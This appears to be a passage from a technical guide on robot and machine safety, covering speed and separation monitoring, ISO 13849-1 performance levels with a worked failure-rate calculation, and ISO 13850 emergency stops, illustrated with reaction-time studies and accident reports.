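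Productivity losses can be severe if people are near the arm all the time. Parma and colleagues simulated a robot picking and placing for 15,000 seconds, using recorded human movements. Under the standard speed limit, the robot averaged 15 per cent of full speed and completed 41 laps. The limit treats everyone nearby as walking towards the arm, including people who are standing still or leaving.

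Their alternative predicts the smallest distance between the person and the arm during a stop, accounting for the person's acceleration, and lets the arm steer around the person. In one version, the arm completed 994 laps but strayed far from its path, which could bring it into contact with other equipment. A second version keeps the arm close to its path and slows it when necessary. This reduced the average deviation by 63 per cent in simulation and by about half on a real UR10e.

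The prediction assumes that the person's acceleration stays constant while the arm brakes. With the brakes used in the experiments, an arm moving at 2 m/s takes 0.95 seconds to stop. If a worker who has been standing still steps forward and reaches walking speed within half a second, she covers about 1.1 m before the arm stops, far more than the 0.25 m allowance meant to absorb such errors. The controller updates its prediction 500 times a second, but once the arm is too close, a better prediction does not make it stop any sooner. The recorded people could not react to the arm, so the experiments do not show how they would behave beside a machine that swerves.

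Other simulations have found smaller gains. Bajrami and colleagues cite work by Scalera and colleagues in which zones that change size with the robot's movement cut total task time by up to 60.8 per cent compared with a static version of ISO/TS 15066, and by up to 26.5 per cent compared with a similar dynamic method. These results assume that the system knows exactly where the person is.

Results from factories are more modest. Bajrami and colleagues at the Fraunhofer institute for manufacturing in Stuttgart installed cameras in two working robot cells, each with a laser scanner that stopped the robot when someone entered a protective field. Over several shifts, the cameras recorded where people went and whether they were working at the cell or just passing. The researchers then replayed these movements against different field sizes and counted the stops each would have caused.

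A large field lets the robot move fast but stops it for everyone who walks by, while a small field causes few stops but requires a lower speed or harder braking. The researchers chose the field size that lost the least time overall. In one cell, this reduced the safety distance from 1.744 to 1.435 m. Across both cells, output rose by 9 per cent on average.

At a given speed, the arm needs the same distance however rarely people enter part of the field, so rare entry alone does not justify a smaller field. A smaller field requires a lower speed or better brakes. Reducing the pallet truck's field by 310 mm, about the same reduction as in the Fraunhofer cell, would lower its permitted speed from 1000 to about 770 mm/s. Output can still rise if the machine stops less often.

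The cameras had no connection to the robot's safety system, and a safety engineer reviewed each proposal before anyone changed the field. A detection error could therefore lead to a worse proposal but could not cause the robot to hit someone. Bajrami and colleagues report that the companies would not have allowed the installation otherwise.

A robot can also be worth having if it is slower than a person. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) compares a soldering robot in a Korean factory with a human worker who takes a ten-minute break every hour. The robot takes longer per part, but its projected total output passes the worker's after about an hour. The projection uses the robot's nominal speed, without the pauses and slowdowns when someone brings or removes material, so the robot would take longer to catch up in shared use. The output figures also don't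 include the operator's work testing finished parts while waiting.

Owners may be reluctant to change a distance even when a gain has been measured. Bajrami and colleagues found no customers for their tests beyond the two companies. Firms worried about data protection, and even the two that took part were reluctant to alter a safety concept that had already passed its acceptance test, because any change requires a new risk assessment. In a survey of German robot integrators cited by the researchers, 75 per cent said safety standards limit the performance of collaborative robots, but only 32 per cent thought it worthwhile to use recorded data to reassess a cell already in operation.

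## How reliable the control system must be

The separation distances given so far protect people only if the machine stops once the safeguard reacts. In the stacking cell, the chain from the curtain to the brakes includes contactors, switches that cut the power to the arm's motors. If the cell has only one contactor and its contacts weld together, the arm keeps moving after the curtain reacts, and the 848 mm separation distance doesn't protect anyone.

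ISO 13849-1 covers how reliable this chain must be and how a designer can check this. *Functional safety of machine controls* (Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues, 2019) explains the 2015 edition with worked circuits. The 2023 edition is longer and better organised, but Pilz's *EN ISO 13849-1* describes it as a clarification that brings no new technical concepts. Europe will withdraw the 2015 edition after 15 May 2027.

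The 2023 edition requires the designer to start by specifying in detail what each safety function must do, and someone must review the specification before design work begins. For the stacking cell, it might require that when anything interrupts a beam in automatic mode, the arm stops within 0.45 seconds and stays still until someone presses the reset button, and that the brakes hold the arm if the power fails. The specification includes the time limit because the curtain's position depends on it. In the earlier example, worn brakes raised the total time to 0.52 seconds, so the safety function failed even though the arm stopped.

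The wording also determines which parts the designer has to count. Hauke and colleagues give the example of a guard door that stops five drives when it opens, although only two endanger the person standing there. If the designer includes all five in the safety function, their failure rates add up and the calculated result may miss the function's target. The other three drives can still stop when the door opens, but as part of normal operation.

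### From risk to a required level

A type-C standard may fix the required performance level of a safety function. Otherwise, the designer can use a method in an annex to ISO 13849-1, which asks three questions, each with two possible answers:

- Would the injury be slight and normally reversible, or serious?
- Are people exposed seldom or briefly, or often or for long periods?
- Could the person avoid the harm under some conditions, or scarcely at all?

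A slight injury starts at level a and a serious one at level c. Each unfavourable answer to the other two questions raises the requirement by one level, so the highest result is e. The designer answers the questions as if the safety function did not exist, but may take into account independent measures such as the fence.

The arm could kill the worker, so the required performance level starts at c. According to Hauke and colleagues, exposure counts as frequent if people enter the hazard zone more than once every 15 minutes or spend more than 5 per cent of the operating time there. The worker enters every 40 minutes and spends 1.25 per cent of the shift inside, so both assessors who disagreed about her exposure earlier would have to choose the lower rating.

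For the third question, the 2023 edition has a table of five factors, which Pilz reproduces. One very unfavourable factor, such as high speed or no physical way to escape, is enough to rule out avoidance, and so are three moderately unfavourable ones. An assessor who rates 2 metres per second as a medium speed would still rule out avoidance if the worker is not a specialist and could get out of the way in fewer than half of cases. The required level is therefore d.

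The thresholds are sharp. If the owner speeds up the line so that the worker enters 33 times in an eight-hour shift, which is more than once every 15 minutes, the required performance level rises to e. ISO concedes that assessors can still disagree, but this method at least quantifies exposure.

A designer can also lower the result by one level if a hazardous event is improbable. According to DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), the 2023 edition assumes that the event is probable unless the designer documents a justification for a different estimate, but it no longer explains how to make that estimate. The reduction is not justified in the stacking cell, because the arm sweeps through where the worker stands in every cycle. A good accident record on similar cells would do little to justify it, because the record shows that their present safeguards are good enough, but not whether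 weaker ones would be.

### The five levels

Each level corresponds to a range of dangerous failures per hour, meaning failures that prevent the safety function from working. A curtain fault that stops the arm for no reason is a safe failure and only interrupts production. The years in the table are calculated for a machine that runs day and night.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Per billion hours | One failure on average every | Safety integrity level |
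|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 to 100,000 | 1.1 to 11 years | none |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 3,000 to 10,000 | 11 to 38 years | 1 |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1,000 to 3,000 | 38 to 114 years | 1 |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 100 to 1,000 | 114 to 1,140 years | 2 |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10 to 100 | 1,140 to 11,400 years | 3 |

The last column gives the equivalent in IEC 62061, a second standard for the same job, which grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL). ISO and IEC tried to merge the two standards but failed (Panel Builder US, *Pilz*, 2023). Having two standards causes few problems in practice, because a designer can use a SIL-rated part in a chain designed to ISO 13849-1 if the part is rated for functions used more than once a year.

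A control system needs a low failure rate to reach a given level, but the designer must also deal with faults that have no failure rate. This section covers those faults after the calculation.

### What produces the level

The failure rate depends on the circuit's structure, the reliability of its parts, how well it detects its own faults, and how well it resists a single cause that would disable everything at once.

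ISO 13849-1 sorts structures into five categories.

| Category | Structure | Highest level |
|---|---|---|
| B | One channel of suitable parts | b |
| 1 | One channel of parts well tried in safety applications | c |
| 2 | One channel that the machine tests automatically | d |
| 3 | One fault does not disable the function, and the system detects some faults | e |
| 4 | As category 3, but the system detects nearly all faults, and undetected ones cannot add up to a loss of the function | e |

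Most circuits in categories 3 and 4 have two channels, either of which can stop the machine.

To reach the level d that the stacking cell needs with Category 2, the machine must test the channel at least 100 times as often as someone relies on it, which in this cell means a test every 24 seconds. To test a contactor, the controller has to open it, which stops the arm. The controller could instead run the test when someone breaks a beam and stop the arm by another route if the test fails. That requires a second way to cut the power, so the designer may as well build two channels.

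The calculation uses the mean time to dangerous failure as its measure of part reliability. This is a statistical average, and any one part may fail much sooner. The standard caps the value used at 100 years per channel, or 2,500 years in category 4, so that designers cannot use highly reliable parts to make up for a weak structure.

Diagnostic coverage is the share of dangerous failures that the system detects by itself. The usual method for a pair of contactors is to link an auxiliary contact mechanically to the main ones. If the main contacts weld together, the auxiliary contact cannot return to its rest position, and the controller does not restart the arm. Hauke and colleagues credit this method with 99 per cent coverage. The 2023 edition adds a condition on test frequency. The designer can claim 99 per cent if the test takes place at least once a month, but no coverage if it takes place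 less than once a year. Contactors that switch 12 times a shift meet this condition, but the circuit for a maintenance gate opened every 18 months would need another kind of test.

In a common-cause failure, a single event such as a voltage surge or an overheating cabinet makes both channels fail. These failures are hard to estimate, so the standard uses a checklist worth up to 100 points, including 15 for keeping the channels' wiring apart and 20 for using different technologies. A design needs at least 65 points. The standard's calculations then assume that 2 per cent of each channel's dangerous failures affect both channels.

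### The light curtain's stop, worked through

Suppose the stacking cell runs three shifts a day all year, which means 36 stops a day and 13,140 a year. Two contactors in series cut the power to the arm, and either is enough. Their manufacturer states that 10 per cent of them will have failed dangerously after 2 million operations, the figure Hauke and colleagues use for the relays in one of their examples. At a constant failure rate, it takes about a tenth of the mean time for 10 per cent to fail, so

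mean time to dangerous failure = 2,000,000 / (0.1 × 13,140) = 1,522 years

The designer uses the cap of 100 years instead. One failure in 100 years is about 1,140 failures per billion hours. A single contactor would therefore reach only level c, which is below the level the cell needs.

An arm with two contactors can fail to stop in two ways, one of which is a common-cause failure, where a single cause makes both contactors fail. This accounts for 2% of the 1,140 failures per billion hours, or about 23 per billion hours.

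The second is that one contactor fails without the controller detecting it, and the other fails later. Each contactor fails at a rate of 0.01 per year, so with 99 per cent coverage its rate of undetected failure is 0.0001 per year. Averaged over the 20 years the standard assumes the circuit will be in use, the chance that a given contactor has already failed undetected is 0.001. Either contactor can fail first, so the rate at which both fail this way is 2 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00002 per year, or about 2 per billion hours.

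The total is 25 dangerous failures per billion hours, about one forty-fifth of the rate for one contactor. This calculation simplifies the modelling behind the standard's charts. If coverage were only 60 per cent, the second route would contribute 91 instead of 2, and the pair would drop from level e to level d.

Common causes account for more than nine tenths of the remaining risk. That share depends on the percentage of failures that affect both contactors, which is estimated from a points score. If it were 10 per cent, common causes alone would contribute 114 failures per billion hours. A designer who has duplicated everything and tests it well should therefore work next on the cabinet's cooling and surge protection.

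The contactors are one part of the calculation. It usually leaves out motors, since a motor without power does no harm, but it includes the arm's brakes because gravity can pull the arm down once the power is off. Suppose the manufacturers of the other parts state the figures below.

| Part | Dangerous failures per billion hours | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Light curtain | 20 | e |
| Safety controller | 15 | e |
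| Two contactors | 25 | e |
| Arm's brakes | 200 | d |
| Whole chain | 260 | d |

The failure rates add up because any one failed part can defeat the whole stop. The result is level d, as required. The chain's level cannot exceed that of its weakest part, even if the sum is low enough for a higher level. The brakes contribute more than three quarters of the total, so a more expensive curtain would barely lower it. With a single contactor, the sum would be about 1,380, and the chain would fall to level c.

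A rate of 260 dangerous failures per billion hours means one in about 440 years. Over 20 years, this cell has a 4 to 5 per cent chance of one, and an owner with 100 such cells should expect one every four or five years. Whether a failure injures anyone depends on where the arm is when the next person walks in.

Hauke and colleagues calculate that a two-channel control for a paper-cutting guillotine would have 97 dangerous failures per billion hours, just inside the limit of 100 for level e. This 3 per cent margin is much smaller than the uncertainty in the inputs, because they took some component failure rates from a database and assumed that half of those failures are dangerous. The method compensates by rounding towards the safe side at most steps, so the result is better understood as a cautious rating of the control than as a forecast of how often it will fail.

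It also assumes that failure rates stay constant, which is not true of brakes that wear out. In the guillotine example, the control system must detect when wear has made the machine take too long to stop. The stacking cell needs either the same automatic check or the regular measurement of stopping time recommended earlier.

### Faults that nobody can count

Contacts welding together in a contactor is a random fault. Nobody can predict when it will happen to a particular contactor, but across thousands of them the rate is steady enough to use in calculations. Systematic faults come from a mistake in the specification, design, manufacture, installation or use of the system. They are present in every copy from the moment someone makes the mistake, and they take effect whenever the conditions that trigger them occur.

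Suppose the programmer of the stacking cell lets the arm restart when the beams are clear and the reset button is down. Months later, someone tapes the button down to save time. The arm now restarts as soon as a worker has passed through the beams and is standing inside. No component has failed, and the calculation above still gives 260 per billion hours. The 2023 edition addresses this particular mistake by requiring the program to react to a change in the reset signal, so a button that stays down has no effect.

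Duplication does not help much against systematic faults, because two controllers that run the same program produce the same error at the same time. Making the channels different helps more. Hauke and colleagues report that if two teams write separate programs for a level e function, with different designs and even different specifications, the teams may follow the rules for level d.

Their guide cites estimates of about 25 errors per 1,000 lines in normal software and two or three in well-written software. At the lower rate, a 2,000-line safety program would contain four to six errors. Most would probably be harmless, but nobody knows in advance which ones are not, and there is no failure rate to put in the table. ISO 13849-1 therefore sets requirements for how people specify, write, test and change the software.

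The process is called the V model. On the way down, the team writes the specification, designs the whole program, designs each module, and then writes the code. On the way up, it tests the modules, then the program on its hardware, then the finished functions against the specification. Someone checks the result of each step against the step before. If a programmer only connects already validated function blocks in a simple graphical language, the 2023 edition allows a shorter version that goes straight from the specification to the code.

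The effort increases with the required level. For level c, the programmers may write the specification themselves and have a colleague review it. For level e, the project manager might write it, and a more independent person might review it. At level d, which the stacking cell needs, the team should also trace how data and control pass through the code and run extended functional tests. DGUV describes a new annex with tables of mandatory and recommended measures for each level.

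Changes to the safety program are a common source of errors, often because the original programmer has left. The team has to go back to the step that a change affects and repeat everything from there. If the owner of the stacking cell wants the program to take account of the cameras, the team has to start again at the specification.

The effect of a camera error also depends on how the programmer combines the camera and curtain signals. If the arm may move only when the curtain is clear *and* the cameras show nobody, a camera error can at most cause an unnecessary stop. If either condition is enough, a camera error can let the arm move even when the curtain is interrupted. Hauke and colleagues rule out the second arrangement entirely, and ordinary parts of a program must never overwrite safety signals.

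The cameras can become part of the safety system even if they don't control anything. According to a note in the ISO standard, monitoring systems used for diagnostics count as safety-related parts. If the owner uses the cameras to check that the arm stops properly, and the designer claims diagnostic coverage for that check, the camera software has to meet the standard's requirements.

### Why an ordinary computer earns no level

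A safety function has a performance level only if someone has documented and checked its structure, failure rates, software and working conditions. An office computer comes without this evidence. Its manufacturer did not build it to withstand the vibration and electrical interference beside a robot, and Hauke and colleagues estimate that a PC operating system of 27 million lines may contain up to 50,000 errors. Automatic updates also change the software without anyone repeating the V model.

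A system that has run for three years without a problem has run for only about 26,000 hours. That is too few to show that it meets performance level d, which allows at most one dangerous failure in a million hours. Those hours also cover only the conditions that arose during them. Hauke and colleagues point out that a long record without software failures may just mean that a hidden fault has not yet taken effect, and a change elsewhere in the program can expose it.

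A cloud service adds two problems. The provider can change the software at any time, so the owner's tests may apply to a version that is no longer in use. The answer also has to travel over a network with no guaranteed maximum delay, but the curtain's position depends on a fixed response time. The designer can make the arm stop when answers fail to arrive, but this does not protect against a wrong answer that arrives on time.

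Safety-rated devices routinely exchange messages over ordinary networks that nobody has tested for safety, because the devices at each end add sequence numbers, time limits and checks that detect lost, late or corrupted messages. Undetected errors may account for at most 1 per cent of the failure rate allowed for the safety function. These checks let the receiving device confirm that a message arrived intact, but not that the software that sent it correctly detected an empty cell.

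Ordinary industrial controllers are a partial exception. The standard allows them for levels a and b if they meet the product standards for industrial use. For levels c and d, it allows them in two channels that differ enough to make the same software error unlikely in both. It does not allow them for level e. The safety program running on them must always meet the software requirements, so the level depends on the whole arrangement, including any second channel.

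Software that learns from examples falls outside these rules. According to its introduction, the software clause in the 2023 edition contains no specific requirements for artificial intelligence. Beckers writes in a German article on AI in machine safety that the existing methods apply to AI only to a limited extent. A later section covers what it would take to prove that such software is reliable.

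### Checking the result and removing reasons to defeat it

Validation is the final check that the function meets its specification. The 2023 edition moved the validation rules from a separate part of the standard into the main part because designers knew the separate part less well. The rules require both analysis and testing, including at least a functional test in every category.

In the stacking cell, the designer could interrupt the beams in every operating mode, measure the stopping time with a full load, cut the power mid-movement, and hold one contactor closed to check that the other still stops the arm and that the controller prevents a restart. Tests like these can't confirm a failure rate of 260 per billion hours, so the designer has to check the data and calculation behind that figure separately.

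Validation checks the cell against its specification, so it doesn't catch errors in the specification itself. The 2023 edition therefore requires the early review, and requires designers to minimise people's motives for defeating safety functions while they are still defining those functions. The specification should therefore include the slow mode for fault-finding, because technicians would otherwise bypass the curtain. If a switch selects that mode and turns the curtain off, the switch performs a safety function and needs its own performance level.

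The calculation does not account for defeat, such as someone bypassing the curtain. If a dangerous hardware failure in the cell goes unnoticed for one shift, the cell is unprotected for an average of eight hours in 440 years. If someone bypasses the curtain for one shift each year, the cell is unprotected for 440 times as long.

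## What an emergency stop does and does not do

Unlike a light curtain, an emergency stop works only if someone notices a problem and reaches a control in time. ISO 13850 governs what happens from then on. The current edition, ISO (2015), applies to machines driven by any kind of energy, except hand-held machines and those on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk.

An emergency stop is meant to end or avert an emergency caused by people's behaviour or an unexpected event. The definition also covers damage to the machine and to work in progress, so a worker who presses the button to save a toppling pallet is using it properly.

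### From pressing to restarting

Once a single human action has triggered an emergency stop, the machine must come to rest without further intervention. The function must also be available at all times. The European Commission's *Emergency Stop Devices* (2014), a guidance paper on the machinery law of the time, therefore rejects a device found on some small drilling machines, in which a yellow flap with a red button covers the ordinary start and stop contacts. Pushing the flap presses the stop contact underneath, so the red button does nothing if someone has left the flap open.

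The emergency stop must override every other function in every operating mode, including slow modes for fault-finding. But it must not make other safety functions less effective or interfere with functions that release trapped people or put out fires. ISO gives the example of a magnetic chuck, which holds a workpiece in place and may have to stay on after the stop. The stacking cell's suction gripper has a similar problem.

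Once pressed, the button stays in. Under the first edition of the standard, which ISO published in 1996, the button must not be able to latch without also sending the stop command, because a latched button on a running machine would mislead anyone who saw it. The button's movement must also force the electrical contacts apart directly, because a contact that had welded shut could stay closed if a spring were used to open it.

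While the button is latched, no start command has any effect on the operations it stopped. To end the stop, someone has to release the button by hand, usually by twisting it. Releasing it allows a separate start command to work again but must not itself restart the machine. The handbook must tell users to inspect the machine for the cause of the stop before they release the button.

A latched button is not adequate protection for a technician working under the arm, because a colleague can release it and start the machine. ISO states in a note that the emergency stop does not count as a measure against unexpected start-up. IDEC's *ISO13850*, a guide from a switch manufacturer, notes that the standard does not require protection against unintended release. IDEC sells emergency stop buttons that each worker can secure with a personal padlock, and the guide recommends them. The European Commission's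 paper says padlocks are more typical on devices that isolate the machine from its electricity supply. A locked supply switch protects the technician better because it keeps the power off even if the control system fails.

### Stop categories 0 and 1

ISO 13850 allows two kinds of emergency stop, and the designer chooses between them in the risk assessment. In the definitions quoted by safety consultants Bumpus and O'Donovan, a category 0 stop immediately removes power from the machine's actuators, which are the motors, cylinders and other parts that produce movement. A category 1 stop keeps the actuators powered until they have brought the machine to a standstill, then removes power. These stop categories are unrelated to the categories B to 4 that ISO 13849-1 uses for the structure of control systems.

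Removing power can mean switching off a motor, disengaging a clutch or blocking the fluid supply to a hydraulic ram. Switching off the electricity does not necessarily remove the compressed air that moves a press. After a shirt press crushed its operator in 2002, NIOSH's *Massachusetts Case Report No. 02MA002* recommended linking emergency stops to the pneumatic system.

For the stacking arm, each category has a drawback. A category 0 stop relies on the mechanical brakes in the joints, which may not slow every joint at the same rate, so the gripper can leave its planned path and hit the fence, or jerk the box off its suction pads. In a category 1 stop, the motors slow the arm along its path, but this depends on the drive electronics, which may be what failed. To guard against this, a timer commonly cuts the power after a fixed period, whether or not the arm has stopped. If that period is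 0.5 seconds and the drives don't respond to the stop command, an arm moving at 2 m/s travels a metre before the brakes start to act.

IEC 60204-1, the standard on the electrical equipment of machines, also defines a category 2 stop, which leaves the power on after the machine has stopped. It is unsuitable for an emergency stop because a control fault could set the machine moving again, but it can be useful for protective stops because it saves time. *Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration (2022)* describes cameras that stop a robot when a person enters a high-risk zone. The controller holds the arm in its last position under power. These stops took less than 86 milliseconds on average, compared with the 400 milliseconds the researchers had assumed for a stop that cuts the power.

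The conclusion that this guarantees the robot will not hit the operator is too strong, because the figures are averages over 20 entries for each test and timing started only when the system reported a person. A guarantee would have to use the slowest stop and include the time the cameras took to detect the person.

### Emergency switching off

Emergency switching off is a different function from an emergency stop, although the controls may look much the same. It cuts the electricity supply to protect people from electric shock and other electrical hazards, while an emergency stop ends a dangerous movement. German has separate words for them, *Not-Aus* for emergency switching off and *Not-Halt* for emergency stop.

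If an electrician touches a live terminal in the stacking cell's control cabinet, pressing the red button on the fence will stop the arm, but the terminal may stay live because the button only removes power from the motors. Someone needs to switch off the supply to the cabinet.

On a simple machine, the main supply switch can also serve as the emergency stop. The IEC 60204-1 rules cited by the European Commission allow this if the operator can easily reach the switch and it can safely interrupt the current of running motors. The switch must then be red, against a yellow background if there is one. The Commission regards this as an exception and prefers a normal emergency stop wherever possible. Such a switch can only provide a category 0 stop, because it leaves no power for controlled braking.

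### How reliable the stop has to be

According to the clause IDEC quotes, an emergency stop must reach at least performance level c, or the equivalent SIL 1. The risk assessment or a type-C standard may require more. The light curtain in the stacking cell needs level d, so the emergency stop may have a higher failure rate than the safeguard it supplements. This is defensible because people need the button only when something else has gone wrong.

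The emergency stop button does not cover for every failure of the curtain's stop, because in most cells both stops use the same safety controller, contactors and brakes. In the earlier calculation, the whole chain had 260 dangerous failures per billion hours, 20 of them in the curtain itself. If the two stops share everything else, pressing the button gets around only those 20, which is less than 8 per cent of the total. If a worker breaks the beams and the arm still moves, pressing the button may not stop it either.

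### Which machines one button stops

ISO uses the term "span of control" for the part of the plant that a button stops. This is normally the whole machine, but the designer may divide it if, for example, stopping every linked machine would create new hazards or interrupt production unnecessarily. When setting the span of each button, the designer considers what people can see from it, how they would recognise a danger (by sight, noise or smell, for instance), and what hazards are nearby.

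In the stacking cell, a button that stopped the arm but not the conveyor would let boxes pile up and fall, so its span of control should include both. If the conveyor carries boxes from an oven that shrinks film around them, stopping the oven's belt might leave film to burn inside. The oven could therefore have a separate span of control with its own button, provided it can safely handle boxes that can't leave while the conveyor is stopped.

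ISO requires that people be able to tell at each emergency stop button which machinery it stops (its span of control), preferably from the button's location or a pictogram, because nobody should have to read instructions in an emergency. Pressing one button must not increase the risk in any span of control or prevent someone from starting an emergency stop in another.

These rules rest on a requirement that anyone must be able to decide to press the button without considering the effects. Someone who has to work out whether stopping the line will ruin a batch, or drop a load on someone, will hesitate, so the designer has to settle those questions in advance.

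### Where the buttons go and how to prevent accidental presses

The placement rules that IDEC quotes require an emergency stop at each operator control station, unless the risk assessment shows that it is unnecessary, and at other places the assessment identifies, such as entrances and loading areas. Hand-operated buttons should be between 0.6 and 1.7 metres above the floor or platform. In the stacking cell, this suggests a button on each side of the opening and one inside the fence, within reach of the worker behind the pallet.

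The button must be red, and its background must be yellow as far as practicable. Neither should carry text. IDEC explains that people may hesitate over words they can't read, and even those who can read them may react faster to the colours alone. Any arrow showing how to release the button should be nearly the same colour as the button, because someone in a hurry might think it shows how to press the button.

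An emergency stop button that is easy to press can also be pressed by accident. ISO prefers to prevent this by placing the button away from busy routes, though the designer can also choose a different type, size or shape. A shroud (a collar around the button) is a last resort. IDEC states that the standard did not permit shrouds before 2015, but the 1996 edition allowed measures against accidental operation if they did not make the button harder to reach. In its 2014 paper, the European Commission described collars on construction and mobile machinery and considered a full collar unacceptable in principle unless tests showed it to be suitable.

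Long conveyors often have an emergency-stop rope that people can pull from anywhere along it. The 1996 edition required the machine to stop automatically if the rope broke or came loose, except in cases such as open-cast mines. It also recommended placing the reset where a person could see the whole rope.

Portable controls raise a different problem. Technicians program robots with a teach pendant, a hand-held control that usually has its own stop button. If one pendant can plug into several robots, or works by radio, a frightened person may grab one that is not connected to anything. ISO therefore requires at least one permanently available emergency stop on the machine itself. The manufacturer must also do at least one of these:

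- light up the button, so that it changes colour when it is active
- cover inactive buttons, automatically if practicable
- provide proper storage for unconnected pendants

A radio link can also drop out, so a wireless stop is dependable only if losing the signal stops the machine.

People can also start a machine by accident from a portable control. CDC's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations* describes a demolition robot whose operator wore the remote control on his waist. While he was moving the power cable, the control bumped against the machine, which moved and crushed him against a wall. The robot was not in emergency stop mode. A latched stop would probably have prevented this movement, but ISO 13850's note on unexpected start-up implies that operators should isolate the machine before handling its cable.

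### How long people take to press it

Suppose a colleague sees the stacking arm moving towards a worker. Noticing it and deciding to act takes about 0.5 seconds, stepping towards the button takes 0.6, and reaching for it takes 0.4. In those 1.5 seconds, before the stop begins, a tool moving at 1 m/s travels 1.5 metres, and the stacking arm at full speed would travel 3 metres.

The hand movement can be estimated from Fitts' law, a formula for how long it takes to hit a target of a given size. Helander, Karwan and Etherton (1987), in *A Model of Human Reaction Time to Dangerous Robot Arm Movements*, give it as

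movement time = I × log₂(D/S + 0.5)

where D is the distance to the button, S is the button's size and I is 70 to 120 milliseconds. For a 40 mm button 600 mm away, the result is 0.28 to 0.47 seconds. Doubling the size of the button saves only about a tenth of a second, and putting it where nobody has to take a step saves much more.

Researchers have measured quicker responses when people were already watching the robot with a button at hand. Helander and colleagues asked nine men to hit an emergency button whenever a robot arm moved past its expected position. At 0.15 m/s the arm overran by 60 mm on average, which corresponds to a reaction time of 0.4 seconds. At 0.45 m/s the movement was easier to notice and the reaction time fell to about 0.25 seconds, but the arm overran by 109 mm.

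In a 1984 Japanese experiment by Sugimoto and colleagues, summarised by Helander and colleagues, people pressed a button to raise a robot and it moved towards them instead. The participants were men who had practised and knew to expect overruns. They took 0.53 seconds on average to press stop, and two standard deviations above that average was 1.42 seconds. The slow responses matter most because they are the ones in which the robot reaches someone.

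| Speed of the machine (m/s) | Travel in 0.3 s (practised, hand near button) | Travel in 0.53 s (surprised, holding the control) | Travel in 1.5 s (colleague a step away) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.08 m | 0.13 m | 0.38 m |
| 1 | 0.30 m | 0.53 m | 1.50 m |
| 2 | 0.60 m | 1.06 m | 3.00 m |

These experiments informed a dispute over how fast a robot may move while someone programs it at close range. US and international standards allowed 0.25 m/s. At that speed, the arm travels 355 mm if the person takes 1.42 seconds to respond, and a programmer's face may be only 200 to 300 mm away. A Japanese recommendation of 0.14 m/s reduces the distance to about 200 mm. *A study of human performance* (Beauchamp, 1989) recommended 0.17 m/s for robots without a control that stops them when the user lets go. The nine people in its main experiment let the robot travel further when their task was more demanding,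 the light was dim, or the movement began at the edge of their vision.

Hand-held controls save time, and the position and size of the stop button affect how quickly it can be reached. Collins (1989), in *Experimental Evaluation of Emergency Stop Buttons on Hand-Held Teach Pendants*, timed 12 young men at NIOSH as they moved a hand from a touch pad to a stop button in ten different positions. Average times ranged from 0.11 to 0.17 seconds. Buttons on the front of the pendant were quickest, and 25 mm buttons were about 7 per cent quicker than 13 mm ones. The timer started when the hand left the pad, so these figures exclude the time taken to notice a fault and decide to press the button.

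We can use these numbers to check whether a watchful colleague could replace the stacking cell's light curtain. A worker who walks through the opening at 1.6 m/s reaches the hazard zone, 848 mm away, in 0.53 seconds. The electronics and brakes need 0.40 seconds after the stop signal. This leaves the colleague 0.13 seconds to notice her, decide and press the emergency stop, and Collins's subjects needed about that long just to move a hand across a pendant.

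Deciding to press an emergency stop can take much longer than reacting. *Somatic Safety (2025)* describes workshops in which dancers moved with robot arms while other people stood by with red buttons. In one recording, a woman watched an oddly behaving arm with her hand over the button. She began to follow the arm as it moved lower, and pressed the button about 17 seconds later, when it came close to a dancer's thigh. She said afterwards she had worried about shutting down the robot while the dancer was enjoying the session, and was not sure she had pressed the button properly. This is a single case from an art project, but factory workers also have reasons to wait. Helander and colleagues predict that people will miss more real dangers if management pressures them to "keep the line moving".

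### What accident reports show

NIOSH's *Massachusetts Case Report 94MA021*, from a US programme on workplace deaths, describes a man whose arm was caught up to the shoulder between a conveyor belt and its pulley, with no emergency stop within his reach. The co-worker who found him did not know how to shut off the conveyor and did not understand the victim's instructions, because they had no common language. He would not have needed instructions to press a red button beside the belt. Instead, he fetched another man, who ran about 90 metres to the operator's booth, which would take 18 seconds even at 5 m/s.

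There may also be nobody to press the button. In Washington FACE's *New York Case Report 00WA012*, colleagues found the victim, a bottling line worker, only when they went to see why the line had stopped. The investigators recommended proper safeguards and a stop cable along the entire conveyor. A cable might help a worker who still has a free hand, but not one who is unconscious.

An emergency stop does not undo harm either. In CDC's *Machinist is Pinned Between Parts of Metal Materials Handling Equipment*, a supervisor found a man trapped by a hydraulic beam. The supervisor tried and failed to retract the beam from the control panel, then pressed the emergency stop and cut a hydraulic line to free the man, who died. Designers of machines that can trap people therefore have to provide a way to release a trapped person as well as an emergency stop.

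Reports of deaths can't be used to estimate how often emergency stops work, because they leave out cases where someone pressed the button in time to prevent an injury. They show that an emergency stop depends on an uninjured person being there who knows where the button is.

### When losing power is the hazard

Removing power makes most machines safer, but some need power to hold a load or stay upright. ISO requires the emergency stop to end dangerous movement without creating additional hazards, so the designer can't simply cut all power.

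In the stacking cell, for example, the suspended 20 kg box could fall on the worker if a category 0 stop switched off the vacuum pump. The pump therefore has to stay on, or a valve and a reservoir have to hold the vacuum. The arm also needs spring-applied brakes that engage when the power goes off. If the brakes take 0.1 seconds to grip, an unsupported arm could drop about 50 mm in that time, enough to crush a hand resting on the pallet.

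How hard the machine brakes matters too. If a crane moving at 1 m/s stops dead, a load on a 5-metre rope swings about 0.7 metres past the crane's stopping point. A gentler category 1 stop reduces the swing but lets the crane travel further.

A category 1 stop alone isn't enough for a machine that becomes dangerous without power, because a power cut has the same effect as a category 0 stop and can happen at any time. Such a machine needs brakes, stored energy or mechanical supports that work during a power cut. These also give the designer more freedom in choosing the stop category.

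Balancing robots are harder to stop safely, since springs can't hold them up. A humanoid robot stays upright only because its motors keep correcting its posture, so cutting their power to keep it from hitting someone can make it fall on someone instead. In a simple model, the robot pivots stiffly at its feet, with 60 kg concentrated a metre above the floor. If it is leaning by 3 degrees when the motors lose power, it hits the floor after about 1.3 seconds with around 590 joules of energy. A real robot's joints would probably buckle, which would change where it lands, but it would still fall.

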